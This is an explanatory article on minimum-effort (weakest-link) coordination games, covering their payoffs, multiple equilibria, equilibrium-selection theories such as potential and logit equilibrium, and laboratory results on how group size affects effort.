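# Minimum-effort coordination games: inefficient equilibria and the role of equal budgets

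## What is a minimum-effort game?

A minimum-effort game is a model of a joint project in which everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any participant makes. Economists also call it a weakest-link game. An airport ground crew is a common example. One team cleans the cabin and the toilets, another loads the fuel, another brings the food on board, and the plane can leave only when all have finished. The economist Chaudhuri observes that a single slow team delays the flight and, at a large airport, often delays later flights that day.

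If the cleaners need fifty minutes, the fuel team gains nothing by finishing in thirty. But if everyone else is going to be quick, the fuel team would rather be quick too, because its own pace then determines when the plane leaves. All the teams want the plane to leave on time, and each will work for that as long as it expects the others to. The minimum-effort game reduces the ground crew's problem to a few numbers. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

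### The payoffs

In the laboratory version that became standard, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, asked groups of students to choose a whole number from 1 to 7, all at the same time and without talking. The number stands for effort. Player i then earned

a · min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b · eᵢ + c

Here eᵢ is the player's own effort and min(e₁, …, eₙ) is the smallest effort in the group, including the player's own. Each player earns a for each unit of that minimum, pays b for each unit of their own effort, and receives a fixed sum c. a must be greater than b, so that every player gains when everyone adds a unit of effort.

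The experimenters set a at $0.20, b at $0.10 and c at $0.60, according to Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. The fixed sum was there to keep anyone from losing money. With these values a player's earnings in one round, in dollars, are:

| Own effort | Minimum 1 | Minimum 2 | Minimum 3 | Minimum 4 | Minimum 5 | Minimum 6 | Minimum 7 |
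|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | | | | | |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | | | |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | | | |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | | |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

The blank cells are impossible because no player's effort can be below the group's minimum. If everyone chooses 7, each player receives 7 × $0.20 for the minimum, pays 7 × $0.10 for effort, and receives the fixed $0.60, for a total of $1.30. If everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. If one player chooses 7 and another chooses 1, the player who chose 7 pays for seven units of effort but is rewarded for a minimum of one, and earns $0.10. A player who chooses 1 earns $0.70 whatever the others choose.

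A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only his or her own. Everyone choosing 7 is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to 6 lowers the minimum to 6 and earns $1.20 instead of $1.30. Everyone choosing 1 is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to 2 pays another ten cents without raising the minimum and earns $0.60 instead of $0.70. The same is true at every common level of effort, so all seven cells on the table's diagonal are equilibria.

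Some equilibria are much better than others. The one where everyone chooses 7 is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. People can spot it without training in game theory, yet most of the students in the groups of 14 to 16 ended up choosing the lowest effort.

### Where the game comes from

The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described the problem long before the formula existed. His *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) imagines early humans hunting a deer together. Each hunter understood that he had to keep his position, but if a hare came within reach he went after it, with little concern that his companions would lose the deer. Rousseau was describing people who could not yet think beyond the present moment, while later readers used the same hunt but assumed the hunters were rational.

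*The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) gives payoffs for two hunters. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting the stag alone brings nothing. Each hunter does best by hunting whatever the other hunts, so both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and will take the hare. Skyrms found the same structure in two examples from David Hume. Two men in a boat get nowhere unless both row, and two neighbours can drain a shared meadow only if both do their part. Hume thought that two neighbours could manage this but a thousand people could not.

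In Crawford's interpretation of the stag hunt, each hunter divides his effort between the stag and rabbits, and the smallest effort anyone devotes to the stag determines the chance of catching it. This gives the payoff formula, where b is the value of the rabbits a hunter gives up for each unit of effort he devotes to the stag.

Jack Hirshleifer introduced the minimum rule to the economics of public goods, whose benefits a whole community shares, in a 1983 article. Brooks retells its parable in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The inhabitants of a low-lying island, Anarchia, each build a stretch of dyke against the sea, and the whole island floods once the water tops the lowest stretch. A resident who skimps on the dyke is flooded along with everyone else, so no one can do nothing and still benefit from what the others provide. That is possible when contributions add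 up, as economists had usually assumed they did for public goods.

Brooks also found a flaw in the parable. A resident who wants more protection than the neighbours can build a dyke around his whole plot, including the inland side. On a square island that two people share equally, this takes three side-lengths of dyke instead of two, but the neighbour's low dyke no longer matters. The objection is sound for islands, and it shows that the formula tacitly assumes nobody can secure the reward separately. Ground crews satisfy that assumption better than islanders do, since the fuel team alone cannot get a plane ready to leave.

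Also in 1983, Bryant applied the minimum rule to an entire economy in *A Simple Rational Expectations Keynes-type Model*. Cooper and John (1988) explain the model in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*. Each person's consumption equals the lowest effort that anyone supplies, and everyone likes consuming and dislikes working. At some level of work, a further unit of consumption is just worth the effort it takes. It is an equilibrium for everyone to work at that level, or at any lower level they share, down to zero. Output can therefore stay low without rigid wages and prices or irrational expectations, the usual Keynesian explanations for unemployment. Cooper and John call this a coordination failure, since everyone would gain if all worked more, but no one has a reason to start alone. According to Crawford, van Huyck and his colleagues cited Bryant's model as the motive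 for their payoff formula.

### How it differs from the prisoner's dilemma

The incentives in a minimum-effort game differ from those in the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known model of failed cooperation. In Skyrms's version of the dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 2 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the cooperator with 1. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 1). Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because each player would defect even when certain that the other would cooperate.

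In the minimum-effort game, the best outcome is an equilibrium, because a player who is sure that everyone else will choose 7 earns the most by also choosing 7. A promise to choose 7 is therefore worth keeping if the others believe it and act on it. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where a player who promises to cooperate earns more by defecting.

The obstacle is strategic uncertainty, which means doubt about what the other players will do even when everyone knows the rules and the payoffs. According to Crawford, to choose 7 with confidence, a player has to think the choice so obvious that all the others will probably think it obvious to everyone too. That may be a fair bet with one partner, but with fifteen, any one of them can spoil the result by doubting it, and each player knows that the others can work this out.

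The two games are related, because repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms has the same pair play the dilemma repeatedly, with a 60 percent chance of another round after each one. He compares always defecting with a trigger strategy, which is to cooperate until the partner defects and to defect from then on. Two trigger players can expect 7.5 each over the whole run, while a constant defector who meets a trigger player can expect 7, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, because two constant defectors can expect 5 each, while a trigger player who meets a constant defector can expect 4. The players therefore need confidence in each other to cooperate.

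### Measuring what a bad equilibrium costs

When a game has several equilibria, it is useful to measure how much the players lose in a bad one. Two common measures use total welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs. The price of anarchy is the highest possible total welfare divided by the total welfare of the worst equilibrium. The price of stability divides the same maximum by the total welfare of the best equilibrium. A price of stability of 1 means that some equilibrium gives the players as much total welfare as they could achieve under central direction.

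The first of these ratios comes from computer science. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed it in *Worst-case equilibria* as a way to judge systems in which independent users share a resource. They used the inverse of the ratio above, dividing the worst equilibrium by the optimum. The name came later, according to *Why Study the Price of Anarchy?* in Communications of the ACM.

In the seven-level game, total welfare is highest when everyone chooses 7. This is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. In the worst equilibrium, everyone chooses 1 and each player earns 0.70 instead of 1.30. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.30/0.70, or about 1.86, for any number of players.

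That figure depends on the fixed payment of $0.60, even though the payment has no influence on what anyone should do, because a player receives it in every cell. Without it, the common-effort payoffs run from $0.10 to $0.70, and the price of anarchy is 7. With a fixed payment of $10 instead, the price of anarchy would be about 1.06. The choices, the equilibria and the loss per player ($0.60 between the best equilibrium and the worst) are the same in all three cases.

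Brooks reproduces an even starker two-choice version from a 1998 textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer. Contributing costs 1, and each player receives 2 if both contribute. Each player nets 1 in the good equilibrium and gets 0 in the bad one, so the price of anarchy is infinite, though the game is hardly riskier than the one in the laboratory. The price of anarchy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which outcome is assigned a payoff of zero.

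### Effort with a price and effort from a budget

So far, every unit of effort has cost the player something. Most experiments use this form, called priced effort. Effort can also be scarce because it is limited. With budgeted effort, effort costs nothing, but each player has a fixed amount to divide among several projects and wants to maximize the total reward from them.

*Contribution Games in Networks* (Anshelevich and Hoefer, 2010) models players as points in a network, where each link between two players is a project, such as a friendship or a piece of joint work. Players may split their budgets among their links in any proportions. Both partners in a project receive the same reward, which is never negative and, in the minimum-effort version, depends on the smaller of their two contributions. Much of the analysis concerns pairwise equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium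 because it also considers changes two partners make together.

A budget matters only if players have another use for their effort. With one project and nothing deducted from the payoff for effort, a player can never lose by putting in everything. Once there is a second project, a player who spends an hour on the first gives up whatever that hour would have earned in the second.

Anshelevich and Hoefer count the laboratory game as a special case of their general model, and Crawford's rabbits suggest a way to translate it into that model. Each player has seven units of effort to divide between a shared project, which pays each member $0.20 per unit of the minimum contribution, and a private project, which pays its owner $0.10 per unit. A player who gives e units to the shared project has 7 − e left for the private one and earns 0.20 · min + 0.10 · (7 − e). Every payoff in the table rises by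 ten cents, so the differences between payoffs stay the same. A fixed price on effort is thus equivalent to a budget whose alternative use has a fixed value. In a network that value is not fixed, because what a unit of effort earns in the second project depends on how much the partner there contributes.

In this translation everyone had equal budgets (or uniform budgets), meaning the same total effort to allocate, which was seven units. Players with equal budgets may still divide their effort differently, belong to different numbers of projects, and have projects of unequal value. Two colleagues who each work forty hours a week have equal budgets even if one has a single project and the other has five. A full-time employee and a colleague who works fifteen hours have unequal budgets. If they share a project, the part-timer can match at most fifteen of the other's hours, and the remaining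 twenty-five are useful only on other projects.

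## Why are there so many equilibria, and which one does theory predict?

When everyone is making the same effort, a player who changes alone always loses money. Suppose that everyone chooses effort k.

- A player who goes up by d units pays b·d more for effort. The others are still at k, so the minimum does not move, and the player loses b·d.
- A player who goes down by d units saves b·d but pulls the minimum down by d, which costs a·d in reward. The net loss is (a − b)·d.

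Both losses are positive whenever a > b > 0. Every common effort level is therefore a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who deviates alone ends up worse off. There are no other equilibria unless players randomize, because anyone whose effort is above the group's minimum could save money by lowering it to that minimum.

The number of players does not appear in this argument, and the cost of effort matters only through the two conditions. A pair therefore has the same seven equilibria as a group of fifteen, and so do players who pay one cent per unit of effort and players who pay nineteen. Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, point out that this is odd, since most people would expect a pair to coordinate better than a large group, and players to choose more effort when it costs less.

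When b is between zero and a, the definition of equilibrium gives no guidance on which effort level to expect. If b is zero, choosing 7 never earns less than any other choice and sometimes earns more, so players have no reason to choose anything else. If b is greater than a, each player does best with an effort of 1 whatever the others do.

### Why stricter definitions do not help

Game theorists often try to narrow down multiple equilibria by using stricter definitions of equilibrium, called refinements. A well-known refinement, trembling-hand perfection, requires that the equilibrium choices are still best when every player has a tiny chance of making a mistake.

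Trembling-hand perfection, which tests an equilibrium against mistakes whose probability shrinks toward zero, rules out none of the seven equilibria. For example, if everyone in a group of fifteen means to choose 7, each player might still have a small chance of slipping to 1. Choosing 7 rather than 6 costs a player ten cents and returns twenty cents if none of the other fourteen slips. The extra unit is worthwhile if this happens more than half the time, which requires each player's chance of slipping to be below about 4.8 percent. The equilibrium at 7 therefore passes the test. The other six also pass, because a small enough chance of error cannot outweigh the fixed loss of ten cents from moving one unit away. According to Crawford, two more demanding refinements, properness and strategic stability, also keep all seven.

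These tests check whether players would stick to an equilibrium they already expect, and in this game everyone would. The players still lack a reason to expect one effort level rather than another. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, adds that treating a series of rounds as one long game does not help. Any fixed sequence of common efforts, such as 7 in the first round, 2 in the second and 5 in the third, is an equilibrium of the long game, so it has even more equilibria than a single round.

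### The best outcome or the safest choice

In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a general theory meant to pick a single equilibrium in any game. It prioritizes payoff dominance, so rational players in the minimum-effort game should expect each other to choose 7.

A cautious player might instead make the secure choice, which is the effort level with the highest worst-case payoff. With the standard payoffs, that level is 1, because each additional unit of effort lowers the guaranteed payoff by ten cents.

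Payoff dominance and security both ignore how much a player stands to gain or lose. With the standard payoffs, a player who raises effort from 1 to 7 risks $0.60 for the chance to gain $0.60. If effort cost one cent per unit instead of ten, the same move would risk $0.06 to gain $1.14, and only an extreme pessimist would turn that down. If effort cost nineteen cents, the move would risk $1.14 to gain $0.06. In all three cases, payoff dominance selects 7 and security selects 1, whether there are two players or two hundred.

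Payoff dominance predicts people's first choices in the game better than random guessing, but not well enough. Crawford found that it matched 31 percent of first choices in the large groups studied by van Huyck and his colleagues and 37 percent in randomly matched pairs, while picking one of the seven numbers at random would match 14 percent. The match rate would have to be much higher to support the theory, because its argument for choosing 7 assumes that everyone else will choose 7 too.

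### How sure does a player have to be?

Suppose a player is unsure whether each of the others will choose 7 or 1, and believes that all of them will choose 7 with probability q. Choosing 7 earns $1.30 with probability q and $0.10 otherwise, an average of $0.10 + $1.20q. Choosing 1 earns $0.70. The two are equal at q = 0.5, so choosing 7 earns more on average if the player thinks it more likely than not that everyone else will choose 7.

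For other payoffs, the break-even probability is b/a. Each unit of effort above 1 costs b for certain and brings in a with probability q, so it raises the expected payoff when q·a is greater than b. Because q is the same for all six units, a player who expects to gain from one unit expects to gain from all of them, and has no reason to choose an intermediate effort such as 4.

Group size comes in through q. If the others choose independently, and each picks 7 with probability p, the chance that all n − 1 of them do is p multiplied by itself n − 1 times. The condition becomes

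pⁿ⁻¹ > b/a

The table gives the lowest p at which choosing 7 breaks even.

| Number of players | b/a = 0.25 | b/a = 0.50 (standard) | b/a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

In a group of fifteen, then, a player needs to think that each of the others is about 95 percent likely to choose 7. If each is 90 percent likely, there is only a 23 percent chance that all fourteen choose 7, and choosing 7 earns an average of about $0.37, little more than half the sure $0.70. Halving the cost of effort lowers the required confidence only from 95 to 91 percent.

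The calculation assumes that players' doubts are independent, which may exaggerate the effect of group size. Fourteen people from the same class who have read the same instructions may all find 7 obvious or all find it doubtful. If they always choose alike, q equals p and group size makes no difference. Crawford notes that beliefs can also strengthen the effect of group size, because people who expect large groups to fail choose low efforts in them, which makes those groups fail.

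The same condition also produces mixed equilibria. If every player chooses 7 with the break-even probability and 1 otherwise, everyone is indifferent between the two, so nobody gains by changing. Such an equilibrium exists for each of the 21 pairs of effort levels, and the probability of choosing the higher level is always the same.

Mixed equilibria are hard to take seriously as predictions. In a pair, raising the price of effort from ten cents to fifteen raises the equilibrium probability of choosing 7 from 0.50 to 0.75, although common sense suggests that it should fall. It rises because each player's probability has to keep the *other* player indifferent, and when effort costs more, the other player needs a higher chance of being matched at 7. A mixed equilibrium is also unstable. If people choose 7 slightly more often than the equilibrium probability, 7 becomes strictly better and everyone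 should move to it, while if they choose it slightly less often, everyone should move to 1. The break-even probability is more useful as the border between beliefs that favor 7 and beliefs that favor 1.

### Potential: one function for the whole group

The break-even condition shows what a player should do with a given belief, but not which belief to hold. Harsanyi and Selten's second criterion, risk dominance, is meant to fill this gap by comparing how much a player loses by being wrong about the other's effort. In a two-player game with two effort levels one unit apart, a player who leaves the high equilibrium alone loses a − b, and a player who leaves the low equilibrium alone loses b. The equilibrium with the larger loss is risk-dominant, so high effort is risk-dominant when a − b is greater than b, or equivalently when b/a is below one half.

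The standard payoffs are exactly at that border, so risk dominance does not favor any equilibrium in a pair. Harsanyi and Selten's theory then considers a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose any of the seven levels. For this player, raising effort to 4 is worthwhile because the partner chooses 4 or higher with probability 4/7, but raising it to 5 is not, because the probability of 5 or higher is only 3/7. Without payoff dominance, the theory therefore predicts 4 in pairs, and Crawford reports that it predicts 1 in large groups.

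Goeree and Holt remark that there is no agreed way to extend risk dominance to more players and many levels of effort. They use a potential function instead. This is a single function of everyone's choices which, whenever one player changes course, changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. For the minimum-effort game it is

V = a · min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b · (e₁ + … + eₙ)

To check this, suppose only one player changes effort. The minimum term changes by the same amount as in that player's payoff. The cost term does too, because the player's own effort is the only part of the sum that changes.

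The potential function counts the reward once but counts every player's costs, whereas total welfare counts every player's reward too. When all n players choose the same effort k, the potential equals (a − n·b)·k, so it is largest at the highest effort if a is greater than n·b and at the lowest effort if a is smaller. With a = $0.20 and b = $0.10, two players produce an exact tie, and with three or more the lowest effort has the highest potential. In a group of fifteen, effort would have to cost less than about 1.3 cents a unit for the highest effort, 7, to maximize the potential.

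One can see where the factor n comes from when a group moves up from one common effort level to the next, one person at a time. In a group of fifteen, each of the first fourteen to move pays ten cents and gets nothing for it, because someone is still at the old level, so they have to trust the rest to follow. The fifteenth pays ten cents, raises the minimum and receives twenty. The effects of each person's move on their own earnings add up to a loss of $1.30, although everyone is ten cents better off once they have all moved. When the group moves back down, only the first person loses by moving, and the other fourteen each gain ten cents by following.

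The same condition can be derived from a player's beliefs. A player who has no idea how likely each of the others is to choose 7 might treat every value of that probability, p, between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Averaged over those values, the chance that all n − 1 others choose 7 is 1/n. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile if 1/n is greater than b/a, or equivalently if a is greater than n·b. With fifteen players, the chance is about 7 percent, well below the 50 percent needed to make choosing 7 worthwhile.

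The prediction from maximizing potential thus depends on both the cost of effort and the number of players, unlike the set of equilibria. But no player is trying to maximize potential, and at each of the seven common effort levels, no single player can raise it by changing effort. The predicted effort also jumps straight between 1 and 7 when the cost crosses a threshold. Goeree and Holt calculate that n·b/a, whose critical value is one, was about seven in the large groups tested by Van Huyck and his colleagues and exactly one in the pairs.

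### Logit equilibrium: what happens when people make mistakes

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, supplied a reason for potential to matter. They dropped the assumption that people always make the best choice and assumed instead that people usually make good ones, with expensive mistakes rarer than cheap ones. In the logit rule they used, the probability of choosing effort e is proportional to

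exp(π(e)/μ)

where π(e) is the expected payoff from that effort and μ measures the amount of noise. If one choice is expected to earn μ more than another, people choose it about 2.7 times as often. When μ is very large, choices are random, and as μ approaches zero people almost always pick the best option.

A player's expected payoffs depend on the other players' choices, which are also noisy. In a logit equilibrium, the choice probabilities that players use to calculate their expected payoffs match those that the logit rule then produces. Logit equilibrium is a special case of quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995 and which allows other patterns of error.

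A version with only two choices, 7 and 1, shows the effect of noise. With μ at $0.50 and the standard payoffs, the only logit equilibrium for a pair has each player choosing 7 half the time. In a group of fifteen, each chooses 7 only 23 percent of the time, because somebody is almost certain to choose 1 and any extra effort is wasted. With noise, a higher cost of effort also reduces effort, as common sense suggests. In the pair, cutting the cost to five cents raises the share choosing 7 to 78 percent, and raising it to fifteen cents lowers the share to 22 percent.

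Anderson, Goeree and Holt let players choose any effort within a range, fractions included. If F(e) is the probability that a player chooses e or less, and f(e) is the density of choices at e, the equilibrium satisfies

μ · f′(e) = f(e) · [a · (1 − F(e))ⁿ⁻¹ − b]

The term in square brackets is the expected gain from a little more effort. The extra effort raises the minimum only if all n − 1 others are above e, but it always costs b. The density of choices rises with effort where this gain is positive and falls where it is negative. The most common effort is therefore the one at which the chance that everyone else chooses a higher effort equals b/a. With the standard payoffs, half of all choices lie above that point in a pair, and 95 percent do in a group of fifteen. In the larger group, the most common effort is therefore close to the bottom of the distribution, and higher efforts become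 steadily rarer.

For any amount of noise, this equation has exactly one solution, even though the game without noise has an equilibrium at every level of effort. As the noise approaches zero, the solution approaches the equilibrium with the highest potential. In the tied case of two players, it approaches the middle, an effort of 4 on the seven-point scale. Anderson and colleagues also showed that efforts fall when the cost of effort or the number of players rises.

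A later paper, *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004), explains how people might reach a logit equilibrium without calculating it. Each player keeps adjusting effort in whichever direction raises the expected payoff, moving faster when there is more to gain, while random shocks push the effort up or down. The shocks stand for miscalculation, curiosity, boredom and the like. If this process settles, it settles on a logit equilibrium, and the paper proves that it is stable in every game with a potential function.

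Yi (1999) points out in *A Quantal Response Equilibrium Model of Order Statistic Games* that the uniqueness result depends on letting people choose any effort in a range. With a finite list of efforts, as in most experiments, there are several logit equilibria once the noise is low enough, and any of the original strict equilibria can be the limit as the noise goes to zero. In the two-choice example with fifteen players, when μ is cut from $0.50 to $0.05, there is one logit equilibrium in which nearly everyone chooses 1 and another in which nearly everyone chooses 7. Which one people reach depends on where they start, so the theory alone does not predict the outcome here.

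Yi also changed the payoffs so that the penalty for being above the minimum grows with the square of the distance. As the noise disappears, the limit is now the most efficient equilibrium, even when the minimum decides the reward. This is because a small overshoot now barely reduces a player's payoff, while an equally small undershoot still lowers everyone's reward in proportion. The pessimistic forecast for large groups thus results partly from assuming that each extra unit of effort reduces the payoff by the same amount.

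Another weakness of the logit rule is that it depends only on expected payoffs. Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium*, argue that people choose some options more often than their payoffs warrant because those options are easy to notice or will cause less regret. They add that if the amount of noise is the same in every game, the standard theory can have trouble explaining why people play close to a Nash equilibrium in one game and far from it in a similar one. Allowing for noticeable or low-regret options can explain the difference without changing the noise. In the minimum-effort game, 7 may be such an option, since it is the top of the scale and the best outcome for all.

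*Coordinating under incomplete information* (Asheim and Yoo, 2007) studies players who choose without error but do not know each other's payoffs, which vary independently from person to person. The game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium, so private information alone need not select one equilibrium as noise in players' choices does.

### Evolution and learning

Crawford approached the problem from biology. The biologist John Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, a rare mutant that uses a different one earns less than the rest. Evolutionary stability therefore depends on how a player's payoff compares with other players' payoffs, whereas Nash equilibrium depends only on whether a player could have earned more by choosing differently.

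In the minimum-effort game, a player can reduce their own payoff and still end up earning more than everyone else. Suppose that fifteen players all choose 7 and one drops to 6. That player's payoff falls from $1.30 to $1.20, so the move is a mistake by the ordinary standard of maximizing one's own payoff. But the others, who still bear the cost of choosing 7, fall to $1.10. If players copy whoever earns the most, the lower effort will spread. This can happen at every level except the lowest, so everyone choosing 1 is the only evolutionarily stable outcome.

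When a population plays in randomly matched pairs, however, a deserter hurts only one partner at a time. With sixteen players, those who stay at 7 earn about $1.29 on average, since fourteen of their fifteen possible partners are also at 7, while the deserter earns $1.20. Crawford shows that with the standard payoffs all seven levels are stable if the population has at least four members. The theory therefore predicts a difference between large groups and pairs without assuming noise.

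He also acknowledged its shortcomings. Unlike mutants, students in a laboratory choose their numbers, and it is unclear why an intelligent student would give up ten cents to make everyone else lose twenty. The definition is also too sensitive to the details of the rules. If a small fraction of a large group could choose the lowest effort without reducing anyone else's reward, high effort would become evolutionarily stable, yet few analysts would expect people to behave very differently. The theory also does not cover behavior in the opening round.

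Crawford's answer was that players choose their efforts but not the beliefs behind them. People who have watched the same rounds still draw slightly different conclusions, and those differences can have the same effect as mutations. *Adaptive Dynamics in Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1995) develops the idea formally. In a simplified version of the model, a player's next effort is a value between their last effort and the group's last minimum, plus a random shock that represents the player's own interpretation of events. Someone who chose 6 when the minimum was 4 might aim for 5 and, after the shock, choose 4 or 6, or occasionally 3. The shocks become smaller as people gain experience.

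Without shocks after the first round, players above the minimum would move down toward it and nobody would go below it, so the group would settle at its initial minimum. With shocks, the minimum falls if even one player goes below it. It rises only if every player at the bottom moves up and nobody else drops down to take their place, which almost never happens in a large group.

Crawford calculated how likely the minimum is to fall. If fourteen players are above the minimum and each has a 1 percent chance of going below it in the next round, the minimum falls with probability 0.13. At 5 percent the probability is 0.51, and at 10 percent it is 0.77. Misjudgment that would hardly be noticeable in any one player is therefore enough to lower the whole group's choices within a few rounds. Pairs also face upward pressure, because a player who was at the minimum knows that he or she may have been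 the only one holding it down, and so has good reason to try a higher number.

How far a group's effort falls depends on how fast the ratchet lowers it and how fast the players learn. Crawford proves that if the shocks die away quickly enough, efforts are certain to converge on a common level. Which level is a matter of chance, so two groups playing under identical rules can end up at different ones. Other evolutionary models, by Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob and by Peyton Young, hold the chance of a mutation constant over time and then let that chance approach zero. For a large group rewarded by its minimum effort, these models predict a single long-run outcome, the lowest effort. But they predict the same outcome for any larger group, and play can take a very long time to reach it.

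The learning model is realistic, but it depends on data for the size of the shocks and the opening choices. Crawford does not consider this a defect, and he cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who compared purely theoretical treatments of coordination to trying to prove by logic that a joke must be funny.

The learning and logit accounts both explain why large groups do badly, but they predict different long-run behavior. In the logit equilibrium, people's choices stay scattered indefinitely, while in Crawford's model the scatter dies out and the group settles on one effort level. The accounts also differ on how the cost of effort, b, affects behavior. Goeree and Holt observe that as long as b is between zero and a, the best reply to any set of efforts is to match the lowest of them, so a theory in which people simply move toward their best reply makes the same prediction for low and high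 costs. In the learning model, the cost can matter only by changing people's initial guesses or the size of their shocks. In the logit equilibrium, a higher cost lowers effort directly, even in a group of two.

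## What do people do in experiments?

### The 1990 experiment

Van Huyck and colleagues had undergraduates at Texas A&M University play in groups of 14 to 16. Each group played several rounds under one set of payoffs, and most then played further series under changed conditions. After each round the experimenters announced only the lowest number anyone had chosen, which was all players needed to work out their own earnings. In a few cases they announced everyone's choices instead, but Crawford reports that this seems to have made little difference. A student could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session.

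Treatment A used the standard payoffs, under which each unit of effort cost ten cents. Treatment B made effort free. Treatment A′ returned to the standard payoffs with the same people, and treatment C kept those payoffs but divided the group into pairs (and in one case a group of three). Some people kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners after every round.

| Treatment | Players | Cost of a unit of effort | Result |
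|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14–16 | $0.10 | 72% chose 1 by round 10 |
| B | 14–16 | none | 84% chose 7 at once, 96% by round 5 |
| A′ | 14–16 | $0.10 | 84% chose 1 by round 5 |
| C, fixed pairs | 2 | $0.10 | 90% reached 7 within seven rounds |
| C, changing pairs | 2 | $0.10 | no clear trend |

In treatment A, first choices were spread widely over the scale and then fell quickly. Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that the minimum was 1 in all seven large groups from the fourth round on. Each student would have earned $13 if everyone had chosen 7 in all ten rounds, compared with $7 if everyone had chosen 1. In the tenth round, 28 percent of the students, or about four in a group of fifteen, still chose more than 1, although the extra effort cost them money and had earned them nothing for several rounds.

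Nearly all the students chose high effort in treatment B, where it cost nothing, so confusion about the payoffs is unlikely to explain the low choices in treatment A.

Treatment B also gave each group recent experience of high effort, but when the cost came back in A′, the students reached the bottom faster than they had in A. The break-even condition helps to explain why. Suppose a student expected the others to behave as they had at the end of treatment B, each choosing 7 with 96 percent probability. If their choices were independent, all fourteen others would choose 7 about 56 percent of the time, and with the standard payoffs, choosing 7 breaks even at just over 50 percent. The margin was thin even for someone who thought the return of the cost would change nobody's behavior, so anyone who suspected it would make a few people more cautious had good reason to be cautious too.

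The people in the fixed pairs had just ended up at the lowest effort twice as a large group, yet within a few rounds with a single partner most of them were choosing the highest. Weber counts 12 of 14 fixed pairs as reaching the efficient equilibrium. Treatment C always came last, so experience may have contributed, but the same experience did not help the changing pairs.

A player who keeps the same partner has a reason to teach that partner to choose higher numbers. If one player chooses 7 while the other chooses 1, the first earns $0.10 instead of $0.70. If the other follows in the next round, both earn $1.30, and the extra $0.60 makes up for the first player's loss. When partners change every round, the learner's next partner gets that benefit instead. Crawford thinks that only the fixed pairs used their choices to teach, and that students in the other treatments looked at past rounds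 mainly to predict what others would do. Teaching is harder in a group of fifteen, because all fourteen others have to learn before the teacher benefits.

The changing pairs are also the fairest test of the theories that treat each round as a separate game. The potential function gives an exact tie for two players, which roughly fits these pairs' aimless drift. Those theories leave out teaching, which may be why they predict too little effort from the fixed pairs.

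### Group size

Weber collected the results of several experiments that used versions of the same seven-level game. The table gives the share of groups at each minimum in the fifth round.

| Group size | Number of groups | Minimum of 7 | Minimum of 2 to 6 | Minimum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
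| 9 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The minimum effort dropped most when groups grew from two players to three. Groups of three ended with minimums across the whole scale, so the outcome at that size depended heavily on who was in the group. No group of six had a minimum above 3.

*Creating Expectational Assets in the Laboratory* (Knez and Camerer, 1994) is the source of the groups of six and some of the groups of three. It reports that combining two groups into a larger one always hurt. This is partly arithmetic, because if one group has settled at 5 and another at 3, and nobody changes their effort, the combined minimum is 3 and the members of the better group lose. They avoid this loss only if the members of the weaker group raise their effort before they have seen the others reward it. Knez and Camerer describe players' shared beliefs about the minimum as a group's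 asset or liability, and in these terms a merger puts the better group's asset at risk.

Arithmetic also explains much of the effect of group size in the first round. *Do we all coordinate in the long run?* (Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe, 2023) studied 78 groups of four. Average effort in the first round was about 5, but the average group minimum was between 2.5 and 2.8. The lowest of four scattered numbers is usually well below their average, and the lowest of fifteen is lower still, so this can happen without anyone being especially pessimistic. Players then see their group's minimum and adjust to it.

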